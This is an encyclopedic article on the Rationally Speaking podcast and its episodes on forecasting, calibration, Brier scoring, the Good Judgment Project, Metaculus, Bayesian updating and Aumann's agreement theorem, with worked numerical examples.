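# The Rationally Speaking Podcast on Forecasting, Calibration and Changing One's Mind

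## The podcast, its host and its episodes on reasoning

Rationally Speaking was an American podcast about science, philosophy and reasoning that ran from January 2010 to December 2021. Julia Galef, a writer with a degree in statistics, hosted it throughout, with the philosopher of science Massimo Pigliucci as co-host until 2015. Most of its 263 episodes are about particular subjects, from parapsychology to the price of health care. A smaller group is about how to forecast, weigh evidence, disagree, and notice that one is wrong. Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) is also about these topics.

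### History and format

The show began under New York City Skeptics, a nonprofit that promotes critical thinking and science education. In Rationally Speaking's *About the podcast*, Galef recalls that the group sponsored the show and that Benny Pollak produced it in his Greenwich Village studio. PodM8's *Rationally Speaking Podcast*, one of several directory pages that copy the show's feed, dates the first episode, "Why be rational?", to 21 January 2010. "Love, a Skeptical Inquiry" and "Can History Be a Science?" followed in February, and new episodes then came out fortnightly. Play Podcasts' *Rationally Speaking Podcast* lists the whole run at about 230 hours of audio, with a median episode of 51 minutes.

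Early episodes often had no guest. Galef and Pigliucci discussed a topic such as willpower, intuition or peer review, or answered questions from listeners. Judging by the descriptions at Play Podcasts, seven of the ten episodes from February to June 2012 had no guest. In the other three, both hosts questioned a guest. Much of the arguing was therefore between the hosts. For instance, when Pigliucci reported on his experiment with Stoicism in December 2014, he and Galef debated the problems with the philosophy.

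Pigliucci left in the spring of 2015 to focus on other projects, according to Galef. He had presumably announced this at the fifth-anniversary show that February, when he made what the episode's blurb calls "a surprising and poignant announcement". His last episode, which Play Podcasts dates 21 April 2015, was recorded live at the Northeast Conference on Science and Skepticism. In it, the two hosts discussed the topics on which they had changed their minds since the show began.

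After that Galef recorded and produced the show herself, and it became an interview programme. Every episode from May 2015 to July 2018 has a guest, nearly always only one. The guest usually defended a thesis, often from a new book or paper, while Galef raised objections. This gave a single argument much closer examination than a chat between co-hosts would. The change also removed her co-host, the only regular participant whose job was partly to disagree with her.

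The show paused for almost a year after episode 244, at the end of November 2019, and came back on 9 November 2020. Its last episode, a conversation with the economist Michael Faye about giving cash to poor people, came out on 23 December 2021. In June 2026, that episode was still the newest entry in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking Podcast*.

The official Rationally Speaking site misdates some later episodes, so their dates are worth checking before citing them. It lists episodes 249, 250 and 252 in January and February 2020, which cannot be right because the show was on its break then and the site dates episode 248 to 22 December 2020. The feed dates all three to early 2021. Differences of a day or so between the site and the feed are common, and the dates for episode 244 differ by five days (25 November on the site, 30 November in the feed).

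Galef studied statistics at Columbia University. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and she was its president until 2016. So for several years she was teaching techniques for better judgment while interviewing people who studied the subject. Some of her guests were involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or worried about dangers from advanced AI. The EA Forum entry on Galef lists Holden Karnofsky, William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Kelsey Piper and Peter Singer among her guests, and Ord's 2021 episode covered AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

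### From debunking to uncertainty

The publisher's blurb still describes the show as exploring "the borderlands between reason and nonsense". That description fit the first years well. PodM8's list for spring 2010 alone includes "Fluffy Thinking", "When Smart People Endorse Pseudoscience" and "Nonsense on Stilts", which shares its title with Pigliucci's book on telling science from bunk. A live show on the book followed in 2011, then an episode on parapsychology in 2012. According to Play Podcasts, in 2013 the hosts interviewed the vaccine specialist Paul Offit about alternative medicine and the philosopher Maarten Boudry about whether science can be clearly separated from pseudoscience.

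Debunkers usually start with a claim they already have good grounds to reject, then show where it goes wrong and why people believe it. This is useful work, but it is poor practice for most of the decisions people face, such as whether to take a new job or whether a drug is worth its side effects, because nobody has sorted the true claims from the false ones beforehand. A person could be right about every homeopath and astrologer and still be far too confident when judging a job or a drug.

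The later change was one of emphasis, since the first episode's title and some other early shows had already pointed to the wider problem. In August 2010 the hosts discussed when a non-expert may reject what experts agree on. Pigliucci had argued in a talk that non-experts are not qualified to do so, and the two went on to harder cases, such as fields whose experts disagree or that may have no real experts. That autumn they interviewed the political scientist Brendan Nyhan on why false political beliefs survive correction, and the social psychologist Carol Tavris on how people justify their own mistakes.

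The podcast's focus shifted from other people's errors, as in "When Smart People Endorse Pseudoscience", towards people's own. In August 2019 Galef released "Stuff I've Been Wrong About", an interview with the geneticist Razib Khan, who had published a list of 28 things he had changed his mind about over a decade. According to Metacast's *Rationally Speaking Podcast*, the list ranged from genetics to politics and religion, and Galef wanted to know why he had changed his mind and what he had learned from his errors. Other episodes from these years showed the same shift. In "Overconfidence" (2016) she and the management scholar Don Moore discussed the forms that overconfidence takes and whether its benefits ever outweigh its harms. In "Moral Uncertainty" (2017) William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, applied the idea that one's own judgments may be wrong to ethics, where people seldom think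 of themselves as estimating anything.

Pigliucci's departure is an obvious possible reason for the change in emphasis, since pseudoscience was his subject. Galef's work at the Center for Applied Rationality is another. A third is that the distinction between science and pseudoscience had become a less useful guide. The hosts had discussed the unreliability of published medical research as early as November 2010, and by the middle of the decade such episodes were frequent. In 2014 they covered p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a publishable result), in 2016 medical treatments that turn out not to work, and in 2017 the weaknesses of a famous test for implicit bias. If peer-reviewed findings can fail this often, "believe the science" is little help in deciding how far to trust any one of them. The episode descriptions don't show which of these explanations mattered most.

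Galef returned to the question of trusting experts in September 2021, when she interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper about covering COVID. They discussed how much to trust the advice of the US Centers for Disease Control, what Piper had got wrong, and whether ordinary people should try to assess the evidence themselves. In 2010 the standard example was climate change, where the consensus was firm and most dissenters were not specialists. A new disease is a harder case because the experts are still learning about it.

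In the second half of the run, Galef also devoted episodes to subjects other than reasoning, including obesity, kidney donation, open borders and the industrial revolution. She continued debunking as well, and in 2019 a guest argued that the Stanford Prison Experiment, a classic of social psychology, was largely fraudulent.

### Credence and motivated reasoning

Two ideas recur in the episodes on judgment. The first is *credence*, which is how strongly someone believes a claim, given as a probability from 0 to 1. A credence of 1 means certainty that the claim is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means that it seems as likely as not. Someone whose credence in rain this afternoon is 0.3 must have a credence of 0.7 that it will stay dry, since the two have to add up to 1. The number reflects the believer's information about the weather, so a neighbour who has seen the radar may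 reasonably have a different one.

Credences are useful because decisions depend on how likely something is, which a plain yes or no leaves out. Suppose carrying an umbrella all day is a nuisance of 1 unit and getting soaked is a harm of 5. For someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected harm of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units, compared with 1 for taking it. So a person who thinks it will probably stay dry should still take the umbrella. The break-even credence is the nuisance of the precaution divided by the harm it prevents, here 1/5, or 0.2.

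The greater a possible harm, the less credence is needed to justify a precaution, and this reasoning runs into trouble when the harm is extreme. Galef discussed such extreme cases in 2017 with the philosopher Amanda Askell. They started with Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is enormous and little is lost by being wrong. Askell is not religious, but she argued that the wager is much harder to rebut than most people think. The two then discussed whether to treat very small probabilities as zero, whether it matters how well anyone can measure the risk, and what to do about the chance that the person describing the huge payoff is running a scam. Play Podcasts has an outline of the episode.

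The second idea is *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether one wants its conclusion to be true. For example, a man who drinks four cups of coffee a day reads about two studies of similar size and quality. One links coffee to heart trouble, so he looks for flaws and finds that the sample was small and many of the coffee drinkers also smoked. The other links coffee to a longer life, and he forwards it to his sister without reading past the summary. The flaws may well be real, but he was wrong to look for them in only one of the studies.

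Uneven scrutiny is sometimes justified, though. A cardiologist who knows of thirty good studies that found coffee harmless has reason to look twice at one that finds harm, because those studies, unlike a fondness for coffee, are evidence about whether coffee is dangerous. The cardiologist and the coffee drinker may behave in much the same way, which is part of why motivated reasoning is as hard to catch in oneself as in others. Motivated reasoning also distorts credences. Two equally good studies with opposite findings should leave the coffee drinker about as worried as he was before, but he comes away reassured.

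Galef's guests disagreed about whether this is a malfunction. Tavris described self-justification as a way of protecting our good opinion of ourselves from awkward facts. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, a guest in 2015, is known for a different account, in which reasoning evolved to help people argue and persuade others. If he is right, people should generally be better at defending a view than at testing it. The evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban went further in 2017, arguing that being wrong can be strategically useful, and Galef debated with him how useful it is. Their dispute matters because advice to reason more evenly is much easier to accept if self-deception does more harm than good.

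### How sure, when to change, and how to disagree

Someone who thinks in credences, and knows that wishful thinking can distort them, still has to decide how sure to be, when to change their mind, and how to treat people who hold the opposite view.

The central episode on forecasting is Galef's October 2015 interview with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran forecasting tournaments. Other episodes address the subject indirectly. In 2016 she asked the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt whether it is worth speculating about the far future, given how badly people forecast. In 2018 she and the former poker professional Annie Duke debated why people ignore the part luck plays in their decisions, and whether admitting to uncertainty makes a person look weak. Poker is a good setting for studying the role of luck, because a player can bet correctly and still lose the hand.

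The second question had the widest range of guests. In 2016 the writer David McRaney described people who had changed their minds on emotionally charged matters, including 9/11 conspiracy theories. In 2018 Galef spoke to Kal Turnbull, the founder of Change My View, a Reddit forum where changing one's mind in an argument is normal. The last episode before the long break included an interview with Stephanie Lepp, whose own podcast is about people who have had a serious change of heart, including a former neo-Nazi. These stories come from people who did change, so on their own they cannot show how often the same arguments or experiences fail to change other people's minds.

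Some guests discussed disagreement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson talked about a theorem that seems to imply that rational people can't keep disagreeing once they have shared what they know. The philosopher Dan Fincke discussed whether civility has drawbacks, and Galef had invited him after a disagreement on Facebook that she found productive. A disagreement with the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel in December 2020 went less well. They argued about, among other things, whether cannibalism is wrong if everyone involved has consented. Two months later, Galef asked the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt on the show to help her understand what she and Sandel had been disagreeing about.

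## Forecasting and calibration

Nobody can show that a single forecast of 60% was wrong, because the forecaster called the event likely but not certain. A long run of forecasts is easier to judge, because anyone can compare the stated probabilities with how often the events happened.

### Scoring forecasts

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims an 80% probability, about 80% of them prove true. *Resolution* is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from events that will not. The *Brier score*, which reflects both, is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, so lower scores are better. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

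Suppose that 60 of 100 events happen. Anna says 60% every time. Her forecast is off by 0.4 for the 60 events that happen and by 0.6 for the other 40, so her score is (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24. Ben says 90% for 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 happen. His score is (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.15. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts have any resolution, so only his help someone who needs to know which events to prepare for.

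Another forecaster, Carla, sorts the events exactly as Ben does but says 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 30%. She is wrong 20 times out of 100 and scores 0.20, which still beats Anna's score even though Carla is badly overconfident. Good calibration by itself is therefore a modest achievement, since anyone who knows how often a type of event happens can be well calibrated by always giving that frequency as the forecast.

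The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone whose credence is 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 0.7. Reporting 0.9 to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by answering 0.5 to every question.

### The Good Judgment Project

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces Philip Tetlock's interest in forecasting to the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He then collected experts' predictions for roughly two decades and concluded that the average expert was about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee.

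Phil Tetlock had better news about forecasting when he came on Rationally Speaking in October 2015. In *Phil Tetlock on "Superforecasting"* (2015), he and Galef discussed what his teams of volunteers were doing right, how far skill at predicting politics or economics carries over to other parts of life, and "the problem of meta-uncertainty", meaning how sure to be of one's own probability.

The teams belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university groups to predict hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea or a rise in the gap between Spanish and German bond yields. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains that each group could use whatever methods it liked and that the best Brier score won.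 The tournament used the original form of the score, which adds the squared gaps for "it happens" and "it doesn't" and so doubles every figure in the example above.

The volunteers were not very average, though news stories often described them that way. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that 83% were men, 74% were US citizens and 57% had postgraduate training.

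The project's best evidence about what works comes from experiments it ran inside the tournament. Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to conditions testing training in probabilistic reasoning, work in teams, and "tracking", which meant putting the top performers together. All three improved accuracy. Without random assignment, keen forecasters might have chosen the training and then done well for other reasons. Some of the other findings do have this problem. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, time spent thinking and frequent updating, but people who spend longer on a question and update more often may simply care more about getting it right.

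Each year the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, found that they stayed highly accurate for two years, over hundreds of questions on many topics, even though some must have been lucky at first and could be expected to slip. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to Slate Star Codex, a blog that reviewed Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, compared with about 2% if only luck were involved. The project had moved these people into elite teams after their first good year, which presumably helped them stay at the top. Mellers et al. accept this and call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created".

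The project's official forecasts came from an algorithm that averaged the volunteers' probabilities and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1. A thought experiment from Tetlock's class for Edge (2015) helps explain why. All of the president's advisers put the chance of an event at 75%. The president should go with 75% if the advisers have shared all their information and think alike, because they then amount to one adviser, but should go higher if each of them reached 75% from different evidence. Starting from even odds, one piece of evidence that justifies 75% makes the odds 3 to 1. Two independent pieces make them 9 to 1, or 90%, and three make them 27 to 1, or about 96%. Real forecasters are somewhere in between, since they mostly read the same news.

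### Did the volunteers beat the spies?

The best-known claim about the project is that its volunteers forecast better than professional analysts who could read secret intelligence. Campbell (2015), in *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes a cautious version from NPR in April 2014, which said that "according to one report" the project's predictions were often better than the analysts'. Later versions omit these qualifications. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* says the project beat "everyone else in open competition", including thousands of intelligence staff with classified access.

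Those analysts traded on classified prediction markets rather than entering the open competition. IARPA had these markets running by 2010, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*. The claim therefore compares one crowd's market price with an algorithm's adjusted average of another crowd's forecasts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and concluded that part of the gap came from this difference in method, because the project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market. Tetlock has said, on Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox*, that prediction markets typically do not do quite as well as forecasting tournaments.

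It is still remarkable that volunteers using public information could match people with access to secrets. But the evidence doesn't show that a typical superforecaster would beat a typical analyst, or that expertise is worthless. In *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting*, the chief executive of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, told Thoman that it is best to combine experts with forecasters.

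Galef interviewed Tetlock again as a guest host of *The Ezra Klein Show*, rather than on Rationally Speaking. Ezra's Bookshelf's *Predicting the Future Is Possible. 'Superforecasters' Know How* (2021) dates the interview 3 December 2021. Among other things, they discussed how superforecasters would assess whether robots will replace white-collar workers, and why government agencies are slow to adopt superforecasters' methods.

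### How sure to be of a probability

Meta-uncertainty, or uncertainty about a probability, can sound like a confusion because a probability already expresses doubt. For a single bet, it makes no difference. Someone who thinks the chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 should bet as if it were 0.6.

How firmly a forecaster holds a credence matters once new evidence comes in. Imagine a coin that a casino has tossed a million times and found fair, and a bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. For both coins, a sensible credence in heads on the next toss is 0.5. If each then lands heads three times in a row, the credence should stay at 0.5 for the casino's coin but rise to 0.8 for the bent coin, assuming every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start. A forecaster with a shaky 0.5 should also be willing to pay more for further information than one with a firm 0.5.

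The useful precision of a forecast is also limited. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock says the best forecasters can distinguish 10 to 15 degrees of uncertainty. If those degrees are evenly spaced, each is 7 to 10 percentage points wide, and the difference between 62% and 64% is probably noise even in a superforecaster's estimates.

### Metaculus and betting markets

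The IARPA tournament ended in 2015, the same year the physicist Anthony Aguirre and colleagues launched Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. Aguirre was Galef's guest in the August 2018 Rationally Speaking episode *Anthony Aguirre on "Predicting the future of science and tech, with Metaculus"*. One question in the episode is whether SpaceX will land on Mars by 2030. He and Galef also discussed how to measure the site's accuracy, how to reward good forecasters, and why he hadn't set it up as a traditional prediction market.

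Metaculus users give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a probability distribution for a date or quantity, and can revise it until the question closes. The site combines their answers into a community forecast that gives recent answers more weight. It now scores users with a logarithmic rule. On a yes-or-no question, a user who gave probability p to the actual outcome gets 100 × (log₂ p + 1) points, which is 0 for 50%, about 99 for 99%, and about −564 for 1%. Like the Brier score, this rule rewards honest forecasts, but it penalizes false certainty far more. Metaculus also compares users with others who answered the same questions, so they can't look good just by choosing easy ones.

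In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. This works badly for long-range questions because money received years from now is worth less today. At 5% interest, $1 received in twelve years is worth about 56 cents now, so a 2018 contract on a Mars landing would have traded at about 56 cents even if everyone had been certain of a landing in 2030. Metaculus avoids this problem because its users don't bet money, but this also means they lose only points when they are careless.

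Prices can also be wrong over much shorter periods. In 2021 Galef discussed biased market prices with Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had made money betting against Donald Trump in the 2020 election. Weeks after the vote, prices in some markets still implied that Trump had a real chance of winning. In a 2021 essay, Buterin blamed this partly on the cost of tying up money and partly on well-informed people who didn't trust their own judgment enough to bet.

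Metaculus's accuracy is hard to judge from its scores alone, because they depend on the questions. On events that happen 95% of the time, a forecaster who always says 95% gets a Brier score of about 0.05 with no resolution. Head-to-head contests are more informative. Metaculus has been running tournaments between AI systems and its professional forecasters, which its chief executive, Deger Turan, discusses on The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*. The professionals were still winning in the first half of 2025, but AI develops quickly, and by October 2026 the title of Harford's column presupposed that AI can forecast.

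### Practising on oneself

Most people will never enter a forecasting tournament, and many doubt that their own questions have numerical answers. On episode 197, Doug Hubbard, who wrote *How to Measure Anything*, argued against the idea that some things can't be quantified. His book defines a measurement as any observation that reduces uncertainty by a quantifiable amount, so even a wide range counts if it is narrower than the previous one.

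In episode 208, Annie Duke discusses the role of luck in decisions, which matters for what people learn from their results. She calls judging a decision purely by its outcome "resulting". A forecaster who says 90% and is wrong once may not have made a mistake, and blaming them teaches others to be vague.

*The Scout Mindset* includes a 40-question trivia quiz that readers can use to check their own calibration. For each question, the reader picks an answer and marks their confidence in it as 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% or 95%. They then check whether, for instance, about three quarters of the answers they marked 75% were right. Forty questions are enough to reveal serious overconfidence but not small errors. Even a perfectly calibrated reader who marks eight answers at 75% has about an 11% chance of getting four or fewer right.

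For claims that don't come with a list of percentages to choose from, Galef suggests the equivalent bet test, which she adapted from Hubbard. A person imagines choosing between winning $10,000 if the claim turns out to be true and winning $10,000 if they draw the one grey ball from a box of four. If they prefer the box, their credence is below 25%, and they imagine boxes with more balls, still only one of them grey, until they have no preference between the bets. Someone who prefers the box of four but would rather bet on the claim than on a box of sixteen has a credence between 6% and 25%. Because both bets have the same prize, it doesn't matter how much the person wants the money or dislikes risk.

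In the book, Galef also tallies predictions by Spock, the supposedly logical officer in *Star Trek*. She found 23 that she could check. Events he called impossible happened 83% of the time, and events he gave more than a 99.5% chance happened 17% of the time. The tally is partly a joke about scriptwriters, who need unlikely plans to succeed. But it is also a good example of resolution without calibration, because Spock's forecasts separate the events in the wrong direction, and reversing them would have produced fairly good predictions.

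### Does the skill carry over?

The Good Judgment Project's questions covered many countries and topics, but nearly all were about politics, conflict or economics over fairly short periods. Doing well on them doesn't establish that the same people would do well on other subjects or over longer periods.

In April 2020, the study *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* asked people in Britain to predict the size of the COVID-19 pandemic and to give ranges that they were 75% sure contained the answer. The answer fell within only 44% of the experts' ranges and about 12% of the laypeople's. Knowing the subject helped, but even the experts were overconfident. The paper contrasts them with weather forecasters, who are very well calibrated and get constant feedback. It also cites evidence that practised forecasters on Metaculus beat specialists in disease modelling on several COVID questions,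 which suggests that some forecasting skill transfers between subjects.

Superforecasters have done worse on AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Some of his comparisons are below. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time.

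| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
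| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own benchmark forecasts were more bullish than most, so the typical superforecaster missed by more than he did.

Todd's method was informal. Some of the numbers come from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, others from an article he wrote that March, and the mathematics forecast from a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. He mostly compared central estimates with outcomes, which doesn't test calibration, because a good forecaster's median should be too low half the time. His misses also aren't independent. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts often fell between the two possibilities. Anyone who got that question wrong would have forecast too little progress on nearly every measure in the table.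 He had also argued publicly that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the finding that "almost everyone was too cautious" suits him, although he does report his own worst miss, a 7% chance of AI solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

Some forecasts were too low, but others were accurate or too high. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted very rapid progress and was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

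Even with these limits, Todd's results are evidence against the view that superforecasters are good at predicting in general. A plausible explanation is that politics mostly stays the same over a few months, so cautious forecasts tend to be accurate. But AI scores have been growing in proportion to their size, and a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A cautious forecaster who sees the first rise and expects another two points will guess far too low.

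### Forecasts nobody can score

Some of the most important forecasts will never be scored. In Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (December 2021), Galef asked the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord how to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord's book *The Precipice* had put the risk over the next century at about one in six. That forecast is hard to score because a catastrophe may leave nobody to check it, and a century without one is the more likely outcome under Ord's estimate too.

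Evidence can still limit such estimates. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an earlier interview, Ord separated natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, from those that people create. Humans have existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion, so the natural risk is almost certainly much lower. Survivors will always find that they have survived, which weakens the argument somewhat. Nobody can make the same calculation for engineered pandemics or advanced AI, which make up most of Ord's total risk estimate.

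Another approach is to ask people who have forecast well on questions whose outcomes are now known. The economist Ezra Karger discussed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In the tournament, superforecasters and subject experts debated these risks for months in 2022. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. Todd's review makes the superforecasters' record a weaker reason to prefer their estimates, although someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is.

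Scoring does little to help compare forecasts of tiny probabilities, even when the outcome is known. Suppose one person gives an event a 1 in 10,000 chance, another gives it 1 in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores differ by about one hundred-millionth, yet the first person should have been willing to spend a hundred times as much on preventing it.

One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which Galef and Amanda Askell considered in their 2017 conversation about Pascal's Wager. One in a million is too high a cutoff. If 300 million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, about 300 of them will die. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of that size. The problem arises with bets like a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a payoff of 10⁴⁰, which has the same expected value as a certain payoff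 of 10²⁰. A forecaster couldn't use any track record to tell whether the chance is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰, and the choice changes the bet's expected value by a factor of ten billion. Hájek and Jackson also consider imprecise and undefined probabilities for Pascal's Wager in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. If the probability is undefined, the bet has no expected value to compare with anything else.

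## Bayesian updating and changing one's mind

Forecasters must revise their credences when news comes in, and they can revise too much or too little. *Bayesian updating* means revising a credence according to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the exact amount.

### Bayes' rule

The rule is simplest in odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, because the claim is four times as likely to be false as true. That starting credence is the *prior*. To update it, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false:

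new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the evidence is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, a credence of 3/7, or about 43%. So fairly good evidence can still leave a claim more likely false than true.

Galef explained Bayes' rule to David McRaney in episode 73 of his podcast, You Are Not So Smart. She compares two worlds, one where a hypothesis is true and one where it is false, and asks how likely the evidence is in each. When she asks people about a new haircut, most of them say it looks good whatever they think, so the compliment is weak evidence. Her friend "Jane", who speaks her mind, would seldom say so without meaning it. As an invented example, suppose Galef starts out 50% confident that a person likes her haircut, and anyone who likes it praises it 95% of the time. If an acquaintance who dislikes it would still praise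 it 90% of the time, a compliment raises her confidence to only 51%. If Jane would do so 10% of the time, it rises to about 90%.

Galef admits she has skipped this comparison herself. A colleague she calls Bob complained that another colleague, Amy, was late for meetings. Galef already suspected that Bob was jealous of Amy and took the complaint as proof. Later she realised that Bob dislikes lateness and complains a lot, so he would probably have complained anyway. Drivers make a similar mistake after a minor accident when they find a plausible story in which it wasn't their fault. The story may be true, but bad drivers have more accidents than good ones, so the accident should still make them a little less confident in their driving.

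People also forget the prior. Galef's example is a breast cancer test that is right 90% of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Many doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive result at 90%, or adjust it to 70% or 80%. If 1 in 1,000 people tested has cancer, a figure Galef chose for illustration, the prior odds are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies those odds by 9, so the chance of cancer is about 0.9%.

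Galef told McRaney that she uses principles from Bayes' rule several times a day, mostly without numbers. The main one is to let weak evidence count. Someone who favours the Democrats can admit that a good economy under a Republican president is slight evidence for the Republicans, without switching sides. If they dismiss each piece of evidence because it isn't decisive, they will never notice when many pieces add up. She also warns against treating everything as equally uncertain, which can be an excuse for ignoring strong evidence.

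Adding up weak evidence works badly when somebody else has selected it. If a newspaper prints every success of one party and none of its failures, its readers will see a hundred small items in that party's favor. But it would have printed nearly as many if the party were governing badly, so all hundred together should change a reader's opinion of the party very little.

### Do one-off events have probabilities?

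A die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on 3 because it does so in about a sixth of rolls. A particular war or election happens only once, so it has no such frequency. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper often reject probabilities for such events. They accept a probability for an asteroid strike because astronomers have counted asteroids and understand their orbits. Nobody has a comparable model of nuclear war, so they regard a figure such as 5% as a gut feeling that could be different tomorrow. They also worry that people will compare it with the asteroid figure as if the two had the same basis.

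Galef says a probability describes a person's knowledge, so it doesn't have to be based on a frequency. For one-off events, she defines a credence by the odds at which a person would bet. This definition gives the number a meaning but doesn't make it reliable, since people with poor judgment can also offer odds.

Forecasting tournaments provide a better reply. The Good Judgment Project asked about one-off events, and some people still forecast them much better than others, year after year, which would be very hard to explain if probabilities for such events were meaningless. The reply is weaker for nuclear war over the next century, because nobody has a track record on questions like that. But a government that refuses to give a number must still decide how much to spend on prevention, and its budget implies some view of the risk.

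The Popperians have a stronger argument when they say that Bayes' rule doesn't explain where ideas come from. It only shifts credence among explanations someone has already thought of. A doctor who divides her credence between flu and a cold will keep updating between the two even if her patient has a disease nobody has described yet. She can reserve some credence for "something else", but then she has to guess how likely a cough would be if the patient had some unspecified disease.

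### The theorem about disagreement

If two people both update correctly, it seems they should end up closer together. Galef took up this idea with Scott Aaronson in September 2015, in Rationally Speaking's *Scott Aaronson on "The theorem that proves rationalists can't disagree"*. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved the theorem in 1976. It has three premises:

1. The two people share a prior. Before either had learned anything, they would have given every possible state of the world the same probability.
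2. Both update by Bayes' rule on whatever they learn.
3. Their credences in the claim are common knowledge. Each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

It follows that their credences are equal, even if they have learned quite different things and neither knows the other's reasons.

*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015), a talk to high-school students the month before the episode, went through the short proof. Alice and Bob's common knowledge leaves open a set of possible states of the world. Alice's private information narrows the set further, and in a different state she might have had different information. But if it is common knowledge that her credence in a claim is, say, 70%, she must have that credence in every state in the set. The claim's probability over the whole set is then also 70%. If Bob's credence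 were 40%, the same argument would make that probability 40%, and it can't be both.

People can reach agreement just by telling each other their credences. Suppose somebody draws a number from 1 to 9, and the claim is that it is 3 or 4. Alice learns only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number. Bob's groups are 1–4, 5–8 and 9 alone, and he too learns only which one contains it. Each knows how the numbers are grouped for the other. The number is 1, so Alice says 1/3, Bob says 1/2, and Alice says 1/3 again. If her group had been 4–6, she would have worked out from Bob's 1/2 that the number was 4, and she would have said 1. Bob therefore rules out 4 and lowers his credence to 1/3. They now agree without having given each other any reasons.

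Two people who agree may still have left knowledge unused. Suppose Alice sees one of two tossed coins and Bob sees the other. Each assigns a probability of 1/2 to the coins matching, so they agree at once, although their combined information would settle the question. Agreement in this sense is therefore different from pooling information, a distinction that *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) also draws.

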